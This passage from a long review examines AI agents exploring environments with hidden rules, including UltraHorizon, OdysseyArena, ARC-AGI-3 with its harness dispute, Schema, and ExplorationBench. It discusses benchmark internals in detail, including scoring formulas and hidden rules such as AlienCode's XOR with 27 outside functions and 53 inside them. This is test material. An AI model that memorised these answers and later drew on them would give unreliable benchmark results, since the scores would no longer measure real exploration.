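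The two causes are hard to separate in practice. The first transformation in Sequence Exploration interleaves the two strings, and after six tests GLM-4.5 decided that the second string's letter always comes first in each pair. It went back over tests 1 and 5 and treated them as support, although both had the first string's letter in front. In test 17 it entered the same strings as in test 10 and got a different result. It then reversed its rule without asking what had changed between the two tests. In the results it had quoted, the first string leads on odd-numbered tests (1, 5 and 17) and the second on even-numbered ones (6 and 10). The agent kept assuming that the order was fixed, but it had also misread results it already had.

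### What falling entropy could mean

Luo and colleagues take a decline in token entropy as a statistical sign of locking. Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token it will write. For example, it is 0.69 when the model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, and 0.06 when it gives them 99% and 1%. In all three environments, GLM-4.5's median entropy fell as the run went on, then rose a little near the end, when the agent wrote its final answer.

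An agent's entropy should also fall as it learns, because a good experimenter who has tested letter A ten times has less doubt about what to write than one who has tested it once. Learning is not a very convincing explanation for GLM-4.5's falling entropy, though, because the model found so few rules that it had little reason to be confident.

Median entropy could also fall because of the prompt format alone, even if the agent had not settled on a rule. The prompt tells the agent to write a "Thought" and a "Plan" at every step, and after fifty repetitions the headings and stock phrases are highly predictable. Better evidence would come from comparing the model's confidence in particular rules between runs where it was right and runs where it was wrong. Researchers could also give the agent a result that contradicts its current rule and see whether it revises the rule. The trajectories are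 more persuasive evidence of locking than the entropy curve.

### Is the long horizon to blame?

Low scores could come from the difficulty of each rule or from keeping track of everything over a long run. To find out which, Luo and colleagues ran GLM-4.5 in Mystery Grid with between one and five letters and no limit on steps. The score, normalized by the maximum possible for each number of letters, fell from 34.4 to 5.62 as the number of letters increased. They concluded that the length of the horizon, more than the difficulty of the reasoning, could be the main bottleneck.

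Much of that fall comes from the division. At 20 points per rule, the normalized scores convert back as follows:

| Letters | Normalized score | Points | Rules found per run | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 6.9 | 0.34 | 46 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 70 |
| 3 | 9.37 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 84 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 87 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 88 |

GLM-4.5 found about 0.28 rules per run whether there were two to find or five. If each setting had 32 runs, as in the paper's other experiments with this model, the numbers match 11 rules in total with one letter and 9 with every larger number. (Four equal totals would be an odd coincidence in noisy data, so the exact flatness probably means little.)

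With a single letter, the agent had nothing else to keep track of and no limit on steps, but it still failed about two times in three. So individual rules were hard for this model even over a short horizon. The runs also didn't get much longer as letters were added. Between three letters and five, tool calls rose only from 84 to 88, which is too small an increase to explain why the chance of finding any given rule fell from 9.4% to 5.6%.

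However, GLM-4.5 did worse per letter when it had several rules to find. If it had done as well on each of five letters as it did on one, it would have found 1.7 rules per run. The simplest explanation is that it divided a limited amount of effort among more letters. It made 46 tool calls per letter with one letter and 18 per letter with five, then stopped, although nothing forced it to. It may also have mixed up its evidence about different letters. Requiring the same number of experiments on each letter, or giving each letter its own fresh context, would help separate these explanations. The experiment is decent evidence that GLM-4.5 handled several unknowns badly, but weak evidence that the length of the run was the cause.

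### More steps, and clearing the context

Luo and colleagues also gave GLM-4.5 larger budgets, from 25 steps to 150, with 32 runs at each. In Mystery Grid, its score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In Sequence Exploration it never exceeded 4.08, and in the genetics laboratory it did best with the smallest budget. They argue that the agent becomes overwhelmed by information it cannot synthesize. The decline in Mystery Grid is too small to show this, since 0.74 points is a difference of about one rule across all 32 runs, but the extra steps clearly didn't help much.

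One reason is that repeating an uninformative experiment yields nothing new, however large the budget. Another may be that the harness kept only the 200 most recent messages, or about 100 tool calls at two messages each. The longest Mystery Grid runs averaged about 250 calls. If the same limit applied to them, an agent near the end could no longer see most of its experiments unless it had written them down.

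Their remedy, Context Refresh with Notes Recall, works like this:

1. During the run, the agent writes results and hypotheses in its notebook, which the harness stores outside the context window.
2. When the history approaches the window's limit, the harness deletes every earlier turn and keeps only the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start.
3. The harness tells the agent to read its notes.
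4. The agent continues experimenting, with the notes in place of the history.

This is compaction with the agent's own notes as the shorter version. Luo and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 made better use of extra steps this way. The improvement is consistent with locking, because the fresh start removes fifty near-identical turns that the model might otherwise keep imitating. But it also removes clutter and shows the model its old findings again, either of which could help an agent that was never locked in. The method depends heavily on the notes. If the agent recorded only "the second string comes first", the refresh would preserve the mistake and delete the tests that contradict it.

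### Keeping evidence instead of conclusions

More recent work suggests that how the agent keeps its records matters a lot. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on UltraHorizon in September 2026 with two existing memory systems, and it scored 45.7 and 47.6. Both scores are well above the 2025 human average, but the comparison is rough because the set-up and the judge were different.

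They then used language models to read the records of failed runs and change the harness one component at a time. The resulting harness scored 59.8, with averages between 54.9 and 64.3 across three sets of runs. In Mystery Grid, the only environment used for tuning, the score rose from 56.5 to 70.8. The averages imply that scores in the other two environments also rose by about 10 points.

The new harness logs each observation and its source, and keeps a separate notebook for each kind of rule. It has the agent plan its probes. Before accepting a rule, it checks the agent's draft against every relevant logged observation. If one doesn't fit, it holds the answer back, up to three times. A check like this should have caught GLM-4.5's interleaving rule, which tests 1 and 5 already contradicted.

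Switching off the replay check lowered the Mystery Grid score from 70.8 to 64.1, but the check was not much use alone. In an earlier version without organized tables of observations, the agent submitted an answer in only two of six runs because it couldn't write rules that passed. The check can reject a wrong rule, but the agent still needs evidence to find the right one. An automated search for better prompts found nothing that beat the original wording.

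Encouraging an agent to take notes may not help much without this kind of structure. In Epoch AI's Earthborne Rangers benchmark (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the same card game 30 times and were encouraged to take notes and learn from mistakes. They did not improve, and stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. According to Epoch AI, notes were their only way to carry specific information past a compaction. However, the agents had the rulebook, so they needed to learn good strategy more than hidden rules, and better records might not have been enough.

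### Four kinds of hidden dynamics

An agent in UltraHorizon has to describe the rules. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find rules and then use them. Its main test has 30 tasks in each of four environments, with up to 200 steps in the first environment and 120 in the others.

- **Turn On Lights** has logical rules. Each light switches only when certain other lights are on or off, and a failed attempt returns only a generic message. The agent has to get all of them on.
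- **AI Trading** has noisy numerical rules. Stock prices respond to a few daily factors according to fixed hidden weights.
- **Energy Dispatch** has cycles. The efficiency of wind and solar power rises and falls over hidden periods of 15 to 25 days, while the agent tries to meet demand within a budget and keep emissions low and the grid stable.
- **Repo System** has dependencies. The agent installs software packages until a project runs, but installing one package can change or remove others.

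Xu and colleagues also ran each environment with the rules written into the prompt. The table gives success rates, except for AI Trading, where it gives profit.

| Environment | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, given rules | GPT-5 | GPT-5, given rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn On Lights | 81.7% | 44.2% | 100% | 28.3% | 100% |
| AI Trading | +92.6% | +67.7% | +135.5% | +17.3% | +132.0% |
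| Energy Dispatch | 25.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Repo System | 77.5% | 65.8% | 96.7% | 62.5% | 96.7% |

This comparison separates finding a rule from using it, which the horizon experiment in Mystery Grid could not do. Both models solved every lights task once they had the rules, so their earlier failures must have come from not finding them. Most of the Repo System failures had the same cause. These are 2025 models, and stronger ones may find the rules more often.

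Energy Dispatch is an exception to Xu and colleagues' general conclusion that discovering the rules is the bottleneck. Giving Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 the rules did not help them, so their main difficulty there must have been balancing demand, cost, emissions and stability. People did no better than the models on it.

AI Trading has a different problem in that it requires almost no exploration. Prices move the same way whatever the agent buys, so it can learn the weights by watching. Simple scripts that fitted the weights by linear regression made profits of more than 190%, about twice what people made. The agents could place trades but not run code, so the environment mostly tested whether they could do statistics without it. Language models had similar trouble computing bandit scores until researchers gave them a calculator.

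### Why the 2025 models missed the rules

Turn On Lights is the best test of exploration among the four, because the agent can learn the conditions only by trying switches. In an example of failure from Xu and colleagues, light 3 works only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. With light 1 off, an agent turns on light 2, finds that light 3 now works, and concludes that light 3 needs only light 2. It never tries light 3 with light 1 on, so it keeps the false rule until the rule causes a failure later in the run. This is the same mistake as concluding from three visits near the edge that B always gives a reward.

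They also read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro and labeled the problems in each, sometimes more than one. They found limited exploration in 38 runs, failure to retrieve or prioritize earlier evidence in 27, repetition of invalid actions in 13, and poor planning in only two. Models that more often repeated an action immediately, in the same state and with no progress, succeeded less often. In Turn On Lights, such a repeat cannot work because the rules are fixed and contain no randomness. More reasoning helped. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved 7.5% of the Turn On Lights tasks at its low reasoning setting and 27.5% at its high one.

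For most models, the success rate leveled off well before the step limit. Xu and colleagues read this as a failure to learn from further interaction. Even a good explorer's success rate would level off somewhat, because it would solve the easy tasks first, but the looping suggests that many of the later steps were wasted.

Their evidence about memory is less convincing. In Repo System, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 65.8% of the time with a history of 200 turns, 70.0% with 150, 76.7% with 100 and 70.8% with 50. They conclude that agents cannot reason well over about 200 turns. But a run has at most 120 steps, so if a turn is one step, the 150-turn and 200-turn settings are identical and the 4-point difference between them is noise. That makes the advantage of 100 turns look much less impressive. The harness also kept only actions and results from earlier steps and dropped the model's reasoning, which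 matters for the games in the next section too.

A harder version of OdysseyArena has tasks that can run past 1,000 steps. On this version, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate in Repo System fell from 65.8% to 10%, and two Qwen3 models solved no tasks. The longer tasks are also more complicated, so this drop, like the one in Mystery Grid, can't be attributed to length alone.

### Losing the thread in text adventures

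Unlike these environments, the 25 text adventures that Phan, Mazeika and colleagues used for *TextQuests* (2025) give the agent a large world to remember. Infocom sold these games in the 1980s, and a person can need more than 30 hours and hundreds of precise actions to finish one. Each agent had up to 500 steps per game, and the researchers measured how many of the game's necessary objectives it reached. They ran each model once with the game's official hints and once without.

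The harness kept the full history in the context window, often more than 100,000 tokens, without truncation or compaction, but the agents still lost track of what had happened. In a post on Hugging Face, the researchers describe agents that walked in circles or believed they had picked up items when they hadn't. In *Zork I*, models misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just taken. As the history grew, agents also became more likely to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, much as DeepSeek-V3 did with its blue and white organisms.

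The models on the cliff already had every direction they needed in the context window, so a larger window or a better summary would not have added anything new.

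## Playing games with no stated rules or goal

In the tests described so far, the agent knew what counted as success, such as stating the rules, turning on every light or finishing the adventure. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. The agent has to work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and how to win. The best model at launch scored half a percent. By September another model scored 99.9%, but only 62.7% with a harness that did not keep the model's reasoning between moves. This gap suggests that forgetting can be mistaken for poor exploration.

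### What the agent sees

At each turn, the agent receives a 64×64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colors, or a short series of grids if something moved, and responds with one action. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell as the possible controls. Each game uses some of these, and the agent gets a list of the legal ones. Nobody tells it what a key does, which shape it controls, or what it should try to achieve. The official prompt opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest tells the model how to submit an action and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn.

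*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the public game LS20 as an example. The player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its color. The player has limited energy, and each refueling station works only once. A newcomer knows none of this and sees only colored blocks.

The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". Each has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers checked that a million random moves would not win any level after the tutorial.

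The foundation wants to test four abilities: exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Modeling means turning observations into an account that predicts what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out which situation to aim for, and planning and execution means finding a route there and correcting it when something unexpected happens. The prompt never tells the agent to explore, but an agent that knows it is playing a game without instructions will almost certainly realize it needs to. That makes ARC-AGI-3 easier in one respect than the shared drive, where nothing suggests there is anything to find.

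At least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished all its levels, but many others got stuck. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists five players who finished all nine levels of the game wa30, and others who finished eight, six or five.

### Counting actions against people

ARC Prize scores agents by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of actions an agent used with the number people needed when they first saw the game. Reasoning and tool calls are free, since they don't change anything in the game. The baseline for each level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, is the upper median of the people who finished it, which means third place whether four or five people finished. If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a actions, then

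level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

and an unfinished level scores 0. (The technical report prints a formula that squares the cap as well, which would allow 1.32. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the version above.) ARC Prize had earlier used the second-best person as the baseline and capped level scores at 1.0.

Suppose five newcomers finish a level in 18, 24, 30, 41 and 66 actions. The baseline is 30.

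| Agent's actions | (30 / a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.44 | 115% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 150 | 0.04 | 4% |

Suppose a level takes 20 actions for someone who already knows the rules, and the baseline player spent another 10 finding out how it works. An agent that plans just as well but needs 20 probes scores 56%, and one that needs 40 scores 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes this as a quadratic penalty on exploration. The foundation squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the agent's so that inefficient solutions get little credit. It had seen how well blind search could do in a 2025 preview contest, where the two leading entries tried as many actions as they could in the hope of hitting a winning combination. The better one scored 12.58%.

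The game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the third of six levels counts for 3/21 of the total. It also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes only the tutorial of a six-level game gets at most 1/21, or 4.8%, however fast it was. The official test stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

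RHAE can't show why an agent used 40 actions. It might have made ten unnecessary probes, or it might have understood the level at once and taken an inefficient route. Park and colleagues tried to separate the two with their error rates. Agents with different amounts of success can also get the same total score. An agent that finishes every level with 1.6 times the baseline actions scores about 39%, and so can an agent that plays some games perfectly and makes no progress in the rest.

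### The scores during 2026

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanisms, so scores from different sets are not comparable. The official leaderboard excludes the public set.

The launch scores on the semi-private set were 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. If every game had six levels, an agent would score 0.50% by finishing the tutorial at human speed in about one game out of ten and completing nothing else. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month.

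By September, ARC Prize was testing models with two harnesses, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that only the provider can read, and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these results for GPT-6 Astra, with the cost of each full run to the nearest hundred dollars:

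| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. With the Standard harness, increasing it from medium to max cut the cost by 46% and raised the score by 24 points. The cost fell because the agent finished the games in fewer actions. Every action requires another call to the model, so a long run with little thought per move can cost more than a short run with a lot.

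With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference to the score, probably because extra thinking was partly a substitute for memory. A model that keeps its reasoning can work something out once. Without that reasoning, it has to work it out again every turn from its own notes, which it does better if it thinks longer. But extra thinking was a poor substitute, since medium effort with the adapter scored 36 points higher than max effort without it. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

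More models reached or approached a perfect score in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but does not name the harness. ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December. Citing them, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the Provider Adapter for its perfect score and got 70.3% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the Standard harness, 81.2%, so its 97.72% presumably came from the adapter too.

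| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Cheaper models still mostly fail. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, although the latter got 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, where the puzzles come with worked examples and require no interaction. ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for either model, so memory problems may also explain some of their failures.

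The competition has stricter conditions. Entries run offline on limited hardware, so they can't call the leading models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. An earlier Tufa Labs entry, the Duck, won a milestone prize with a 27-billion-parameter open model that wrote Python code and dropped its oldest messages. According to ARC Prize, the team attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents tested ideas about a game in short batches of actions and kept confirmed rules, ruled-out ideas and reusable scripts in files. Frieder had not trained the agents in how to explore, and attributes the score to a combination of many design choices.

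### An agent that forgot why it moved

OpenAI's engineers did not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.78% on puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes they found in the official harness of the time by reading through the model's attempts.

After every move, the harness discarded the private reasoning that the model had produced before replying. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and conclusions that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

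The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. Some levels take well over 42 actions, so near the end of them the agent could no longer see what it had tried at the beginning unless it had written that down.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games, this time retaining the model's reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret the game before each move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games. The figure is below 100% because the baseline uses only people who finished the level and the ratio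 is squared.

OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, so the experiment can't show whether losing the reasoning or losing the old moves lowered the score more. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested, but ARC Prize's own September results resolve that concern. They show an even larger gap between the two harnesses on games that OpenAI had not seen.

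An agent that retains its reasoning also keeps the half-formed guesses it would not have written down in the notebooks described in the previous section, including why it made its last move. If the agent presses a key to test whether a block is solid and then forgets why, it has used an action and is unlikely to learn much from the result.

### Writing the game as a program

Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below 100%. Zeng and colleagues got the same model to 96.7% on the public games with Schema, a harness that has the agent write its understanding of a game as a working program. Schema has four steps, which the agent repeats as it sees fit.

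1. **Write.** The agent writes a program that takes the current grid, a possible action and a record of anything no longer visible, and predicts the next grid. For LS20, the program has to know where the walls are, what each marker does to the symbol and how much energy remains.
2. **Check.** The harness replays every move made so far and reports each one where the program's prediction differs from what happened. The program passes only if there are none.
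3. **Plan.** The agent names a target, and an ordinary search algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it inside the program. The target can be a win, but it can also be a situation that would settle an open question about the rules.
4. **Act.** The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and reports the surprise to the agent.

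On the third level of LS20, for example, a program that doesn't yet include color markers predicts that the symbol will stay orange. When the symbol turns blue instead, the agent can reconsider before its next move.

Parashar and colleagues' harness also checked draft rules against logged observations, but written rules can't be run as a simulation. If the rules are a program, the agent can run it to try thousands of routes without taking any actions in the game. RHAE counts only actions in the game, so moving trial and error into a simulation greatly improves the score. With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline over all 183 levels. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, where it could keep notes and run any code it chose. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.4% in Claude Code and 86.1% with Schema.

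A program can reproduce the whole history and still be wrong about something the agent hasn't tried. In LS20, a program that treats refueling stations as reusable fits every observation until the agent returns to a spent one. The agent in Turn On Lights that never tried light 3 with light 1 on made the same mistake. Checking the program against past moves can't catch this kind of error, but comparing each new result with the program's prediction catches it on the first move the program predicts wrongly.

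Zeng and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to measure how much each mattered, using Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Written description instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No comparison while acting | 52.4% |

The agents behind these numbers failed in different ways. In AR25, an agent that didn't have to check its history changed its program to suit the current level, and the share of past moves that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. In CN04, where the player has to fit pieces together by their connectors, the agent with a written description kept revisiting the rules for connecting them and took 1,219 actions on one level, compared with 279 for the agent with a program. In LS20, an agent without search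 entered level 5 with a program that passed all 252 checks, but it planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, while the complete version took 65. This was purely a failure of exploitation, but RHAE doesn't distinguish it from poor exploration.

Removing the comparison during action hurt performance the most. On another LS20 level, the agent continued its plan for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty refueling station and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction in the current plan had failed.

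### Beyond the public games

Scores on the public games are weak evidence of performance in unfamiliar environments, because anyone who designs a harness can study the games first. To show this, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. It also took a Duke University harness built around three of the public games and tested it on the rest. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on BP35.

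Zeng and colleagues therefore also tried Schema on two other benchmarks, with GPT-6 Astra. In DiG-bench, the agent has to discover the rules of text-based games and has very few lives. At medium effort, Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives with the basic harness, compared with 19 wins and 34 lives lost with Schema. At maximum effort the difference was smaller, with 19 wins using the basic harness and 21 using Schema.

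MazeBench is a better test of a long horizon. It is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms with 100 gems to collect, and the top 50 human players have played for an average of 37 hours each. In 27,819 actions, the agent with Schema collected 33 gems, compared with a median of 29 for those players. After 20,673 actions it had 30 gems, while the same model in Codex had 23. Around action 2,600, it learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. Some 25,000 actions and at least 20 compactions later, it applied that rule in a new ice maze, and all 38 moves of its route went as the program predicted. This is about the clearest case of an agent retaining and using a hidden rule over a long run, though it is a single run.

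Agents can also score well without a program. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), a coding agent it first built to speed up software for graphics chips, scored 100% on the public games. AVO used Claude Opus 5 with persistent memory and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. It finished all 183 levels with 12% fewer actions than VISTA, a harness that lets the model work with images. NVIDIA presents the 100% score as a rise from a 30% baseline, but 30% appears to be Opus 5's score on the harder semi-private games. The gain due to AVO is therefore unknown, although the result is still impressive.

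A simpler approach, PRO-LONG, keeps the complete history in a log outside the context window and lets the model search it with code. Strands Agents, whose agent toolkit uses the method, reports that it scored about as well as Schema while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. If a searchable log does nearly as well as a verified program, much of Schema's advantage over the basic harness may come from letting the agent look things up reliably.

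### Which score should count

The foundation originally held that every model should get the same prompt, without tools or a special harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that the benchmark should measure the model's intelligence, while a tailored harness adds the intelligence of the people who built it. Human testers start without a briefing, and a general intelligence should be able to do the same. The Duke results support this, since a harness that nearly solved one game did not help on another. A common harness also lets readers compare two companies' models without the results depending on how much work each company's engineers put into the test.

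OpenAI responds that no harness is neutral. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task and to continue after compaction, and it deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A test without retained reasoning or compaction measures a system that OpenAI's customers don't use. The comparison with human testers arguably supports OpenAI's argument too, because the testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

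The two sides were closer than this suggests. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. By Chollet's standard, the Provider Adapter is legitimate. Schema is harder to classify because it was not made only for ARC-AGI-3, but no provider offers it as a setting.

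The choice of harness affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and trails it slightly with the adapter. The adapter's score is the better guide to what an agent will do in an unfamiliar environment, because it comes closer to how people will run the agent. The Standard score is a narrower measure of how well a model decides what to write down when its notes are all it will have, and Fable 5.2 seems to be particularly good at that. Only the Standard score still separates the best models, since several are now within three points of 100% with the adapter.

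### How much was memory, and how much exploration

GPT-6 Astra's shortfall was almost entirely due to memory. At max effort, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Better memory alone would not have raised the score that high if the agent had been choosing bad probes.

GPT-5.6 Sol, two months older, is a more complicated case. Its scores on the public games, all at max effort, come from OpenAI for the first two rows and from Zeng and colleagues for the other two:

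| Harness | What the agent has | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official, July | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's own | Also its past reasoning, with compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex | Also files for notes, and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | Also a checked program, search, and a stop at each surprise | 96.7% |

Restoring the memory recovered 25 of the 87 missing points. That share is rough because the score is squared, and the two teams' set-ups may differ in other ways. Most of the remaining improvement came from help with keeping records, testing beliefs against them, planning routes and stopping when a prediction failed. The model chose its own experiments in all of these harnesses, so it could evidently choose good enough ones once it had the memory and the other help.

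*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* offers another explanation in its subtitle, that the problem is perception rather than planning. That may be true for smaller models, and it fits the Duck's gains from images. But perception can't be the main problem for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its score tripled in OpenAI's experiment while it still read the grids as text.

Memory and exploration are also harder to separate than they appear from the numbers. Finding out what a marker does may take five moves in a particular order, and an agent that forgets its plan after each move can't carry out that experiment, even if it could design it well. Such forgetting probably explains some of the seemingly aimless exploration in July. OpenAI noticed that the agent followed more coherent strategies once it kept its reasoning.

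Much less is known about the models that scored below 1% in March. Opus 4.6 could evidently play TR87 once it had a suitable harness, but it made no progress in BP35 with or without one. Results from a single harness tuned on other games can't show whether it failed to explore, understand or plan in BP35. Giving the agent the rules in advance, as Xu and colleagues did in OdysseyArena, would have distinguished these failures.

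## Learning a world that contradicts its manual

General knowledge didn't help agents much in the ARC games, but it rarely misled them. Outdated documentation, or a familiar-looking command that does something unexpected, can be worse than no information. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten AI systems in two invented worlds that pose this problem, each with a partly wrong manual.

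Invented worlds avoid two problems with using real science to test discovery, according to *该如何评测大模型的探索能力？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase (网易). A model may recall established results from its training text, and checking an answer to an open question can take years of experiments. In an invented world, the model has never seen the rules and a program can check every answer immediately.

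### AlienCode and AlienLogic

AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules. Its programs look fairly ordinary, but SHATTER multiplies, and EMIT(100) prints 127 instead of 100. The language has no command for addition, so the agent has to build it from other operations. Some rules apply only in certain parts of a program.

AlienLogic is a proof checker for a standard logical system with 24 of its rules changed. The agent writes a proof line by line, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Under one changed rule, for example, a proof can cite each premise only once. Some theorems of ordinary logic become unprovable, and the correct answer to those is that no proof exists.

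The procedure is the same in both worlds:

1. The agent gets the manual and a few worked examples, which are ten programs with their outputs in AlienCode and eight accepted proofs in AlienLogic.
2. It explores for four rounds, with up to 12 tool calls in each. A call in AlienCode runs a program that the agent has written and can usually print up to five values. A call in AlienLogic checks one proof.
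3. Before the first round and after every round, the researchers copy the conversation, switch off the tools, and have the copy answer 70 new tasks three times each. The copy also lists the rules it believes. The researchers then discard it, so the agent learns nothing from being tested.

Nearly all the AlienCode tasks ask for a program, which has to work on every hidden test input. The list of rules doesn't count toward the score. The agents know they should explore, and they keep their full history, including their reasoning, so the forgetting that lowered the early ARC-AGI-3 scores is unlikely to explain failures here.

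### Why 100 is a bad number to try

EMIT(100) prints 127 because AlienCode combines each integer in a program with 27 using XOR. This operation compares two numbers in binary and writes 1 where their digits differ and 0 where they match:

| | Decimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| Integer in the program | 100 | 1100100 |
| Hidden constant | 27 | 0011011 |
| XOR of the two | 127 | 1111111 |

However, 100 + 27 is also 127. The two numbers never have a 1 in the same place, so nothing carries and XOR gives the same result as addition. In general,

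n + 27 = (n XOR 27) + 2 × (n AND 27)

where n AND 27 keeps only the 1s that both numbers share. An agent can tell the two rules apart only with a number that shares at least one binary 1 with 27.

| Probe | If the rule is XOR 27 | If the rule is add 27 | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMIT(0) | 27 | 27 | No |
| EMIT(32) | 59 | 59 | No |
| EMIT(100) | 127 | 127 | No |
| EMIT(1) | 26 | 28 | Yes |
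| EMIT(50) | 41 | 77 | Yes |
| EMIT(27) | 0 | 54 | Yes |

Only eight of the whole numbers from 0 to 100 fail to separate the rules, so a random choice would usually work. But the eight include 0, 32, 64 and 100, which are the kind of numbers a programmer would try. An agent that tried those four would have four results in favor of a false rule.

An agent that gets this right at the top level of a program still has to learn that AlienCode uses 53 instead of 27 inside a function. It can't discover this with probes outside a function. To get the number 5, the agent has to write 30 at the top level and 48 inside a function. The function rule matters for 69 of the 70 tasks, and forgetting one conversion often ruins a program.

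### The scores of ten systems

Each system made three separate runs in each world. In AlienCode, no run solved more than 15.7% of the tasks before exploring. The table shows scores after four rounds, and scores when the researchers gave the systems the complete, correct rules, either instead of exploration or after it.

| System | Best run | Mean of three | Worst run | Given rules, no exploration | Explored, then given rules |
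|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.6% | 72.5% | 49.0% | 84.3% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 78.6% | 72.9% | 68.1% | 90.5% |
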